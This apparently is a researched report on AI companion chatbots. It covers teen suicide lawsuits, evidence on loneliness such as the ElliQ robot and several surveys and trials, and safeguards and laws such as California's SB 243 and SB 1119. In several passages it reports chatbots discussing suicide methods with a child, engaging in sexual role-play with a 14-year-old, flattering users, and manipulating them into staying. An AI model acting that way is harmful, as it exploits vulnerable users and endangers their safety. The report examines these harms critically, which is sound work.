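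Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give dangerous replies in between. But even complete transcripts can't show whether Adam would have lived if he had never used ChatGPT, or if it had answered differently.

The number of deaths can't settle the question either, because so many teenagers use chatbots. The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17, and their suicide rate is around 6 per 100,000 a year. If 12% use chatbots for emotional support and their risk is average:

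- teenagers using chatbots for support: 21 million × 0.12 ≈ 2.5 million
- expected deaths a year: 2.5 million × 6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 150

So about 150 of these teenagers would die by suicide each year even if chatbots made no difference. The true number is probably higher, because teenagers who seek support are more likely to be in distress. Some of those who die will have confided in a chatbot shortly beforehand. Lawsuits wouldn't record the cases where a chatbot persuaded a teenager to call for help.

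The cases are much better evidence about the products. If the transcripts show that a chatbot discussed methods with a suicidal child or took part in sexual role-play with a 14-year-old, the company has a serious fault to correct, even if no one can prove that those replies caused a death.

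## Is AI a sound remedy for loneliness, and for whom?

AI is a reasonable source of company for people who would otherwise have none, but a poor choice for people who could realistically meet others. This conclusion rests largely on comparing AI with the company each group would otherwise have, because the large randomised trials of chatbots didn't focus on housebound or isolated people, who may have the most to gain.

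### Loneliness and the technological fix

A technological fix is a technical product used to relieve a social problem without changing its causes. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg argued that social problems are hard to solve because many people have to change their behaviour. A technological fix avoids the need for that change. Safer cars, for example, protect people who drive badly without requiring them to drive better.

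Weinberg favoured technological fixes but accepted much of the case against them. He called them "incomplete and metastable", meaning they may last only for a while, and agreed that they can create new problems. He thought their main value was to allow time for slower social change. His example of the ultimate technological fix was the "soma pills" in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which remove unhappiness without improving anyone's relationships.

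A companion chatbot is available immediately and doesn't require the user to become braver or the neighbours to become friendlier. But *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* traces loneliness partly to the decline of clubs, neighbourhood associations and informal gatherings, and a chatbot doesn't bring any of these back.

A chatbot seems to be a weaker fix than the ones Weinberg admired. He thought the intrauterine device would be more effective than the contraceptive pill because a woman has to choose it only once, not every day. A chatbot is more like the pill, since most of its relief seems to wear off by the next day. He also preferred desalinating seawater to building aqueducts, which take water from someone else. A chatbot is more like an aqueduct if it takes conversations away from the user's friends.

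Companies profit from products that people need every day. In *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, Uğuz (2026) argues that they may profit most from the most vulnerable users, such as bereaved or isolated people, because these users are more likely to become attached. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, also accuse companion companies of exploiting loneliness. These arguments are good reasons to distrust a company's claim that its product cures loneliness, but they aren't evidence that the product fails to help.

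### When nobody else is available tonight

In her 2011 book *Alone Together*, Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a broader criticism, that machines offer the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship. A robot can't care about the person confiding in it, and if it seems to keep an elderly woman content, other people may feel less need to visit her. Some YouTube commenters in *A bridge, not a destination* had a similar worry, that AI would help users just enough to stop them looking for something better.

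The usual argument for using AI to relieve loneliness is that many people have nothing better available right now. CBS News' *Older Americans turning to AI-powered chatbots for companionship* describes Jill Smola, a 75-year-old widow in Orlando who used to care for elderly people. She has a lung condition, can no longer drive and can go weeks without seeing anyone, and she now talks to a chatbot. A friend would be better, but telling her so doesn't give her anyone to talk to.

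Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, argues that China's new restrictions on humanlike companions do not help the people who turned to these companions for comfort. She wants policymakers to find other ways to support those people.

Turkle's criticism is strongest when a family or a government treats the chatbot as a reason to do less, and much weaker as a reason for Smola to turn hers off. Experiments can test whether AI makes users less interested in other people, and some of the results are encouraging. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) reviews a trial of 2,936 Americans in which most of the chatbots tested made people more willing to seek human therapy. In another experiment, students who discussed good social interactions with an AI had more human contact the next day than students who discussed breathing exercises.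 But both experiments used structured conversations with a purpose, which are quite different from open-ended chats with a companion.

### What would the person do otherwise?

Whether AI helps depends on what it replaces, and researchers have compared it with very different things.

| Alternative | How the chatbot compared | Whose situation it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting alone without a device | Less loneliness after 15 minutes | Someone with no company and little to do |
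| Carrying on as usual | Slightly more loneliness after a month | Most adults |
| A one-sentence journal | About the same loneliness after two weeks | Someone who wants to reflect privately |
| Texting a fellow student | A smaller fall in loneliness after two weeks | Someone surrounded by possible friends |

Talking to a chatbot may improve someone's mood more than writing in a journal. Vannoy and colleagues describe a study in which talking to an AI raised well-being more than journaling did. Singapore Management University reports that venting to an AI eased negative feelings more than venting in writing. However, someone who feels less angry after a bad day may still feel just as lonely.

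The best comparison for an individual is whatever they would probably do without the chatbot. This can be written as a rough formula:

net benefit = relief from the chatbot − (chance of human company without it × benefit of that company)

Suppose that one evening the chatbot gives both Smola and Ben, an invented first-year student, 6 points of relief on a 100-point loneliness scale (all the numbers are invented). Without it, Smola has a 5% chance of company that evening, which would be worth 10 points to her. Ben has a 40% chance of going to the common room, where company would be worth 20 points to him because someone he meets in October may still be a friend in June.

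- Smola: 6 − (0.05 × 10) = 5.5 points better off
- Ben: 6 − (0.40 × 20) = 2 points worse off

The same chatbot helps one of them and harms the other, although both may enjoy it equally. We can't tell from the trial of French adults what a chatbot would do for Smola, because many of the participants could have had dinner with somebody instead. The effect on her could also worsen if her relatives phone less because she has a chatbot, which is Turkle's worry in another form.

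### ElliQ in New York

The best-known attempt to help people like Smola uses ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot that starts conversations, suggests activities and makes video calls. New York State's Office for the Aging began offering it to older residents in 2022. According to Fortune (2025), nearly 1,000 people used it in the pilot, and the vast majority reported feeling less lonely.

The programme's most quoted figure is 95%, but sources differ on what it measures. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a "95% reduction in loneliness". West Hawaii Today's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024) reports that 95% of users found the robot helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being. The newspaper's version is far more plausible, and it would be true even if each of those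 users felt only slightly less lonely.

The figure also came from 107 people, not nearly 1,000, and Broadbent and colleagues report no comparison group. All 107 had kept the robot for at least 30 days, so anyone who disliked it and returned it sooner wasn't counted. ElliQ was designed to present the survey itself, and some people may find it awkward to criticise a companion directly. Dor Skuler, who runs the company that makes the robot, is a co-author of the paper.

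A separate survey covered ElliQ users in several programmes in the United States and Canada. Of the 278 people approached, 173 replied, and 80% of those said they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. The people who replied had also used it on more days than those who didn't. If none of the others had felt less lonely, the share would be:

(0.80 × 173) ÷ 278 ≈ 50%

Half would still be a good result, but without a comparison group there is no way to tell how many would have felt less lonely anyway. Loneliness after a bereavement, for example, may ease with time. A widow told Fortune (2023) that she wasn't sure she could have got through her grief without ElliQ. She may be right, but her account isn't enough to show it. Whatever its effect on her loneliness, the robot also helped when she fell at home, by hearing her and calling a neighbour.

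Controlled studies of older people are small. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes one in which 30 older adults living alone had an AI care robot and 30 did not. Over two months, loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the robot group. Other robot studies in the review found no significant change or had no control group. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* includes a study in which people aged 75 and over were less lonely after using an Amazon Alexa device. These results don't justify a confident claim that companion robots work, but they do justify a larger trial, which Broadbent and colleagues also want.

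### Do the loneliest people gain most?

A 2026 survey in Guangzhou, China, found that older people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human ties. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* questioned 427 people aged 60 or over, of whom 168 used AI this way. The researchers measured loneliness with three questions, usually scored from 3 to 9 in total, and adjusted for differences such as health and living arrangements.

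| Strength of human ties | Loneliness of AI users compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| Weak (lower quartile) | 1.6 points lower |
| Middling (median) | 1.1 points lower |
| Strong (upper quartile) | 0.7 points lower |

The result is some evidence of a benefit, because the users should have been lonelier if loneliness simply drove people to AI. But energetic, curious people may be both less lonely and more willing to try a chatbot, and adjusting for health doesn't fully remove that difference. People with strong ties may also have less loneliness to relieve. Among AI users, those more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. All these differences are correlations from a single survey.

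According to Liu and colleagues, a large Japanese survey also found that the positive link between using AI companions and well-being was strongest among very lonely people. This could mean that AI helps them most, but loneliness may also raise their risk of dependence.

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) grouped users by their kind of relationship with AI rather than by how lonely they were. They analysed answers from 467 British and American adults who used AI socially and found five profiles, ranging from people who treated AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected, but the profiles were only weakly linked to loneliness.

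This suggests that someone can feel close to an AI and still be lonely. The result is partly circular, because people who describe a close bond will tend to say it makes them feel close. The profiles are still a reason not to judge users by what they do with AI. People with intimate bonds also valued the AI's practical usefulness, and some users felt deep companionship without believing that the AI had a mind. An earlier study listed in the paper sorted companion users into seven groups, including "fulfilled dependent" and "lonely light" users, so dependence and loneliness don't always go together.

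### Could AI companions widen social inequality?

In *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026), Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue that AI companions could help people with strong relationships more than people without them. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), the researchers expect well-connected people to use AI as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation. Isolated people are more likely to use it as a replacement. With less practice at dealing with others, they may lose social skills, which the researchers call "social deskilling".

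The paper organises earlier research into a theory and reports no new experiment. Some evidence supports its starting point, since Character.AI users with few confidants were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. The later steps are much less certain. To show that AI had eroded isolated people's conversation skills, a study would have to follow them for a long time and test those skills.

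The theory has a precedent in research on the early internet. In 2002 Robert Kraut and colleagues found that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, but worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. They called this a "rich get richer" pattern. The team had earlier linked internet use to small increases in loneliness and depression, but when it returned to the same households, those effects had largely faded. Early results about AI could fade too, but the comparison is imperfect because people in 1990s chat rooms were talking to other people.

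Inequality can also grow while isolated people become less lonely. Suppose AI lowers loneliness among well-connected people from 2.0 to 1.6 on a four-point scale, and among isolated people from 3.0 to 2.8 (again, the numbers are invented). The gap grows from 1.0 to 1.2 points, although both groups are less lonely. In this case, limiting AI would narrow the gap only by making everyone lonelier. If isolated people's loneliness rose to 3.2 instead, the case for limits would be much stronger.

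The Guangzhou survey found the opposite of what the theory would suggest. The loneliness gap between people with weak and strong ties was about 0.9 points smaller among AI users than among non-users (1.610 − 0.671). This is only a correlation in one city, and the theory is about what happens over years. For now, the inequality argument is a reasonable warning about an effect that hasn't been established.

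### The record of human programmes

Programmes that offer human company aren't a certain remedy for loneliness either. Befriending schemes arrange for a volunteer to visit or phone an isolated person regularly. In a 2017 review of 14 trials, Siette and colleagues found a small average improvement in how participants said they were doing (about 0.18 standard deviations), but couldn't draw firm conclusions about loneliness.

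A 2021 trial by Kahlon and colleagues was more encouraging. They randomly assigned 240 people who received home-delivered meals in Texas to get either regular phone calls from briefly trained young callers or no calls. After four weeks, loneliness had fallen about 1.1 points more in the group that got calls, on a scale from 3 to 9 (*d* of about 0.5). That is close to the average difference in Guangzhou, but the Texas result is much better evidence of a benefit because it comes from a randomised trial. The trial doesn't show that a human caller would do better than a chatbot, because it didn't test chatbots.

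In social prescribing, a doctor or other health worker refers someone to a local activity, such as a walking group or an art class. Making friends there would address the cause of the person's loneliness, which a chatbot can't do. But most evaluations of social prescribing only compare participants before and after, so they have the same weakness as the ElliQ surveys. A walking group would also be little use to Smola, who rarely leaves home.

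More company may not be the most effective treatment for loneliness. In a 2011 analysis of randomised trials, Masi and colleagues found the largest effects in programmes that helped people question negative assumptions about others, such as that others will reject them. These programmes reduced loneliness by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, compared with about 0.2 across all programmes. A chatbot could perhaps help people do this, but a sycophantic one might confirm their assumptions instead.

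Cost is the clearest advantage of AI. By 2024, New York had handed out roughly 900 ElliQ robots and was spending about $700,000 a year on the program. That is about $780 a year per robot, or $15 a week, which would pay a visitor for around one hour at the minimum wage. Volunteers don't need wages, but somebody has to recruit, check and train them, and there may not be enough of them.

New York's Office for the Aging also runs volunteer visits, phone networks and senior centres, so its clients don't have to choose between a robot and people. A visiting scheme could offer a chatbot to people on its waiting list. That would be a technological fix in the way Weinberg recommended, as long as nobody lost their place on the list by accepting one.

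## Which safeguards exist, and do they work?

Companies and governments have adopted many safeguards for chatbots, but researchers have tested few of them against the harms they target. The best evidence supports making chatbots flatter users less and encourage emotional bonds less. Much less evidence supports reminding users that they are talking to a machine, which several laws require, because nearly everyone already knows.

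### What the law requires

| Place | Start | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | "Not human" notices and a suicide protocol, for users of any age |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | A suicide protocol for everyone; break reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors |
| California, SB 1119 | July 2027 (main duties) | Time limits, parental controls and a ban on simulated romance, for under-18s |
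| Australia | March 2026 | Age checks before a chatbot can produce sexual or self-harm material |
| European Union | August 2026 | Notice that the user is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to more than apps sold as companions. It covers any AI that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Ruth uses ChatGPT for company at night as well as to draft apologies, so the law probably covers it.

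Children's groups thought SB 243 was too weak. James Steyer of Common Sense Media called it "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. At the same time, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). It would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harm, such as encouraging suicide. Newsom objected that the bill could end up barring minors from AI altogether.

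SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is a compromise that lets children use companion chatbots but regulates how the chatbots behave. It is formally named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version, according to a California Legislature analysis, while OpenAI backed the final bill.

The new law may leave children with less protection for six months. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes SB 243's special rules for minors but sets no separate start date for the deletion, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as California laws usually do. The replacement rules begin on 1 July. Until then, the state would require a suicide protocol but not break reminders for minors.

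New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from companies that break the state's AI companion law, but individuals can't sue, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. In June 2026 the legislature passed a tougher bill on minors, which then needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, reports that the bill would stop chatbots from simulating human relationships with children or encouraging them to keep conversations secret.

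The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and limit the effects of companion chatbots on children. The inquiry collects information but imposes no safeguards. The GUARD Act, a bill two senators introduced the following month, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks.

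China's approach is the most interventionist. Its internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 that would require companies to watch for signs of dependence, prompt users to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over a conversation if the user mentions suicide. The rules would also forbid companies from making it hard for users to leave. In Europe, data protection law has so far had more effect on companion apps than newer kinds of law. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly for failing to check users' ages.

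### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York State Legislature, 2025) requires a notice telling users in New York that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though this is required no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours. It would help most if people became attached because they mistook the AI for a human.

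People seldom need a label to know that they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on persuasion in which 509 people talked to a chatbot with no label. Afterwards, 98% correctly answered that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, so only about ten of them could have learned this from a label. Almost 30% also remembered seeing a label, although there was none.

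A notice is more likely to matter if it tells people something new. In the same experiment, telling participants that the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. The equivalent for a companion chatbot might be a notice that the company earns more when the user stays longer. Nobody seems to have tested whether that would reduce dependence.

Reminders could also do harm. In a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who study media and public health, argue that the effect depends on the conversation (described in Michigan State University, 2026). Someone who turned to a chatbot because they felt alone may become more distressed when told that nobody is there. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* quotes Campos-Castillo's most disturbing example, a young person whose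 last message before suicide said they wanted to join the chatbot in its reality.

The evidence that reminders can backfire comes from individual cases and related research, not a trial, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A company could easily run a trial by randomly varying whether users see a reminder, how it is worded and whether it appears during an emotional conversation, then measuring distress and dependence some weeks later. Lawmakers made the reminders compulsory before anyone had run such a trial.

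### Breaks and time limits

Break prompts are meant to stop long sessions from crowding out sleep and other people. SB 243 requires one at least every three hours for known minors, and OpenAI added its own to ChatGPT in August 2025. Three hours is long compared with use in the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, where even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. Ruth's forty minutes would not trigger a three-hour prompt either.

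SB 1119 replaces the prompt with a time limit. By default, a child will be able to chat for up to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and won't receive push notifications. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The daily limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager could spend two hours on Character.AI and then switch to ChatGPT.

The closest evidence comes from the experiment in which adults gave up AI assistants for two weeks, which suggests that using AI less can lead to more contact with people. But those adults stopped completely, and the heaviest daily users didn't benefit more than others. If the benefit comes from asking people for help again, a two-hour limit could fail to produce most of it, because asking a chatbot about a quarrel takes only five minutes.

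A limit makes more sense for someone like Priya, who chats until three in the morning, because it would at least end the session. But she is an adult, and no American law would impose one on her.

### Flattery and attachment

Changing how a chatbot behaves has the most experimental support of any safeguard, though all the main trials were with adults. Milder versions of the chatbots did better in the trials by Kirk and colleagues (on attachment) and by Ibrahim and colleagues (on satisfaction with social life), but neither found that these versions made people healthier.

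Some companies have tried to reduce sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable. Anthropic reports halving sycophancy in relationship guidance from one version of Claude to the next.

OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance, and in October 2025 it added this to its standard checks before releasing a model. It reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 97% of difficult test conversations about reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI itself defined what counted as acceptable, and software graded the replies. The test doesn't follow users, so it can't show whether fewer of them became dependent.

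SB 1119 turns similar aims into law for children. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- expressing romantic interest in the child
- using flattery out of proportion to the context
- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support

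Several of these match behaviour that users have described. In interviews reported in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), some users said their companions presented themselves as the only ones who truly understood them. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how precious it was to her. Another companion constantly asked its user to reassure it of her love. A rule against discouraging breaks targets an effective tactic, since clingy replies to a goodbye kept people talking in De Freitas's experiment.

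The rule on emotional reliance will be harder to apply. If a 14-year-old writes that her best friend is tired of her, a chatbot may comfort her, but "you can always talk to me" might count as encouraging reliance. A cautious company could satisfy the rule by making its chatbot change the subject whenever a child is upset, but that would leave the girl worse off.

SB 1119 also requires memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, although a company can leave it on for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective safeguards. OpenAI wanted the law to allow some use of memory, and in its letter to Newsom it praised lawmakers for trying to preserve "responsible uses of memory". The British trial gives this position some support, since memory had little effect on attachment and warmth had a much larger one. But memory could weaken a chatbot's safeguards by carrying a dangerous topic from one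 conversation into the next.

Making a chatbot less warm is riskier once someone has become attached. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by a person who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion during a lonely year. An update then made its replies more distant. The user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and left. The same distant replies might not have harmed a new user, which is a reason to set a moderate level of warmth at the start.

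A chatbot can also encourage users to contact other people. The evidence is encouraging but narrow, because the experiments Vannoy and colleagues reviewed used structured conversations with a set purpose. If a companion ended every chat with "have you called a friend?", users could easily start to ignore the question.

Shi and colleagues want regulators to go further and separate emotional conversations from measures of engagement, so that a company can't count a lonely user's extra hour as success. They also argue that rules should address how a person's habits change over months, because each conversation can be harmless by itself. Tracking these changes fits the evidence on dependence better than a list of forbidden phrases does, but companies or regulators would have to monitor people's private conversations for longer.

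### Suicide and self-harm

New York and California both require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. This safeguard has the clearest purpose, and companies have had some success making chatbots respond as intended. In the simulated emergencies described earlier, general-purpose assistants usually responded appropriately, but companion chatbots seldom did.

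Safeguards are less reliable in longer conversations. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of test conversations with several turns. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) points out that testing single messages for acute crises misses problems that develop gradually, and proposes a way to classify what both the user and the AI companion write over many turns.

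Even a good referral is useful only if the person follows it, and there is little evidence on how many do. From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report how many referrals they issued in the previous year, but that count won't show whether users followed them. A rise in the count could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become more sensitive.

Under California's SB 1119, if a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a chatbot company must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Telling a parent becomes compulsory, where practicable, only once the company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes a stricter rule, reporting that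 companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

There is a case for leaving that choice. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use a chatbot and 100 are in immediate danger. Software detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (the numbers are invented):

- correct alerts: 90
- false alarms: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
- share of alerts that are correct: 90 ÷ 1,089 ≈ 8%

Offering a helpline to 999 teenagers who don't need one does little harm, but sending their parents an alarming message does more, particularly if the teenager was writing about the parents. SB 1119 therefore rules out alerts that could put the child at risk of serious harm. However, a teenager could die if a warning is missed, so many false alarms may still be worth accepting.

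### Keeping children out

Character.AI took the most drastic measure of any company. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November, and limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. It also introduced software that estimates users' ages, and an outside company checks disputed cases. The ban should prevent romantic and sexual conversations with any child the software correctly identifies as under 18. No published study shows what the children did instead, or whether they were better off.

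OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT. Its parental controls, launched in September 2025, let a parent set quiet hours, turn off memory and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. They work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager uses the linked account. OpenAI also estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and gives likely minors a more restricted version.

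SB 1119 lets companies either establish users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone. The second option would give Ruth a two-hour limit and a chatbot that won't remember her Thursday conversation. Most companies will probably check ages.

SB 1119 requires independent audits of these safeguards from 2029, but exempts companies with revenue below $500 million until 2032. The exemption probably covers most firms that make only companion apps, the kind of product that did worst in the emergency test. The public will see a summary of each audit, but the copies sent to the attorney general are confidential.

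### Warning people before a companion disappears

Safety measures can cause users to lose an AI companion. Of the 30 disruptions Do and colleagues identified, companies caused 15 at least partly for safety or to comply with laws and other outside rules. Users had no adequate warning in 20 of the 30, and the company offered no practical help in 22.

Some companies did better. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations, and the maker of Moxie, a robot for children, released software to keep the robot's basic functions running after the company closed. On Reddit, the odds that a post expressed loneliness rose 49% more when a company offered no such safeguard (plausible range 7% to 108%). The difference then shrank by about 3.8% a day, so by these estimates it would disappear in roughly ten days.

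That comparison is observational, and a company that helps users leave may differ in other ways from one that doesn't. In an experiment on advance notice, Kim and colleagues (cited by Do and colleagues) found that people felt less loss when warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. The Reddit data are less clear. Poor communication made no detectable difference at first, and only weak evidence links it to a later rise in posts expressing depression.

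Companies can easily warn users before changing their companions, so even modest evidence is enough to recommend doing so. Neither California law requires this notice. SB 1119 will itself change many teenagers' companions in July 2027, when romantic interactions must stop and memory must be off by default. Companies have until then to prepare these teenagers.

### Objections to restriction

Age checks can put users' privacy at risk. A company that collects identity documents or face scans could link a person's name to their most private conversations, and hackers could steal both. In 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which Discord held because of age checks.

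California's method reduces the danger. The phone or computer's operating system passes each app an age bracket, such as 13 to 15, so the chatbot company doesn't need to see a document. But the bracket can be wrong, because it relies on the age someone entered when setting up the device. For example, a child using a parent's old tablet could pass as an adult.

Restrictions may also take help away from the teenagers who have the least of it. Do and colleagues cite research in which some young Character.AI users found losing access highly distressing. New York's Business Council argued that the state's bill on minors would "effectively ban minors" from useful technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The council represents businesses that the bill would regulate, but Newsom raised much the same worry when he vetoed AB 1064.

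The reply is that distress at losing a chatbot doesn't show that it was helping, and that a rule can restrict romance and flattery without cutting off advice. SB 1119, for example, explicitly allows chatbots to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying. The reply therefore answers the objection fairly well for SB 1119 but poorly for a complete ban. It is less reassuring for a teenager with a hostile parent, because the parent controls the settings and can block access entirely until the child is 16.

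Laws regulating what chatbots say raise a difficult free-speech question in the United States. A law requiring a factual notice is usually easier to defend in court than one forbidding a chatbot to express affection. Supporters of these laws say they are safety rules for a product used by children. The early ruling in Megan Garcia's case didn't settle the question, and no higher court has.

People can also move to apps that ignore the rules. When SpicyChat's app disappeared from Apple's App Store, its users could continue on the website. Soulmate users rebuilt their companions elsewhere. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run an openly available model with no age check. A law can still protect the many children who use whatever is easiest. But strict rules on well-known assistants could do harm if they lead distressed teenagers to switch to obscure companion apps that handle emergencies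 worse. Researchers could look for this by surveying teenagers in California and other states before and after July 2027 and asking about every chatbot they use.
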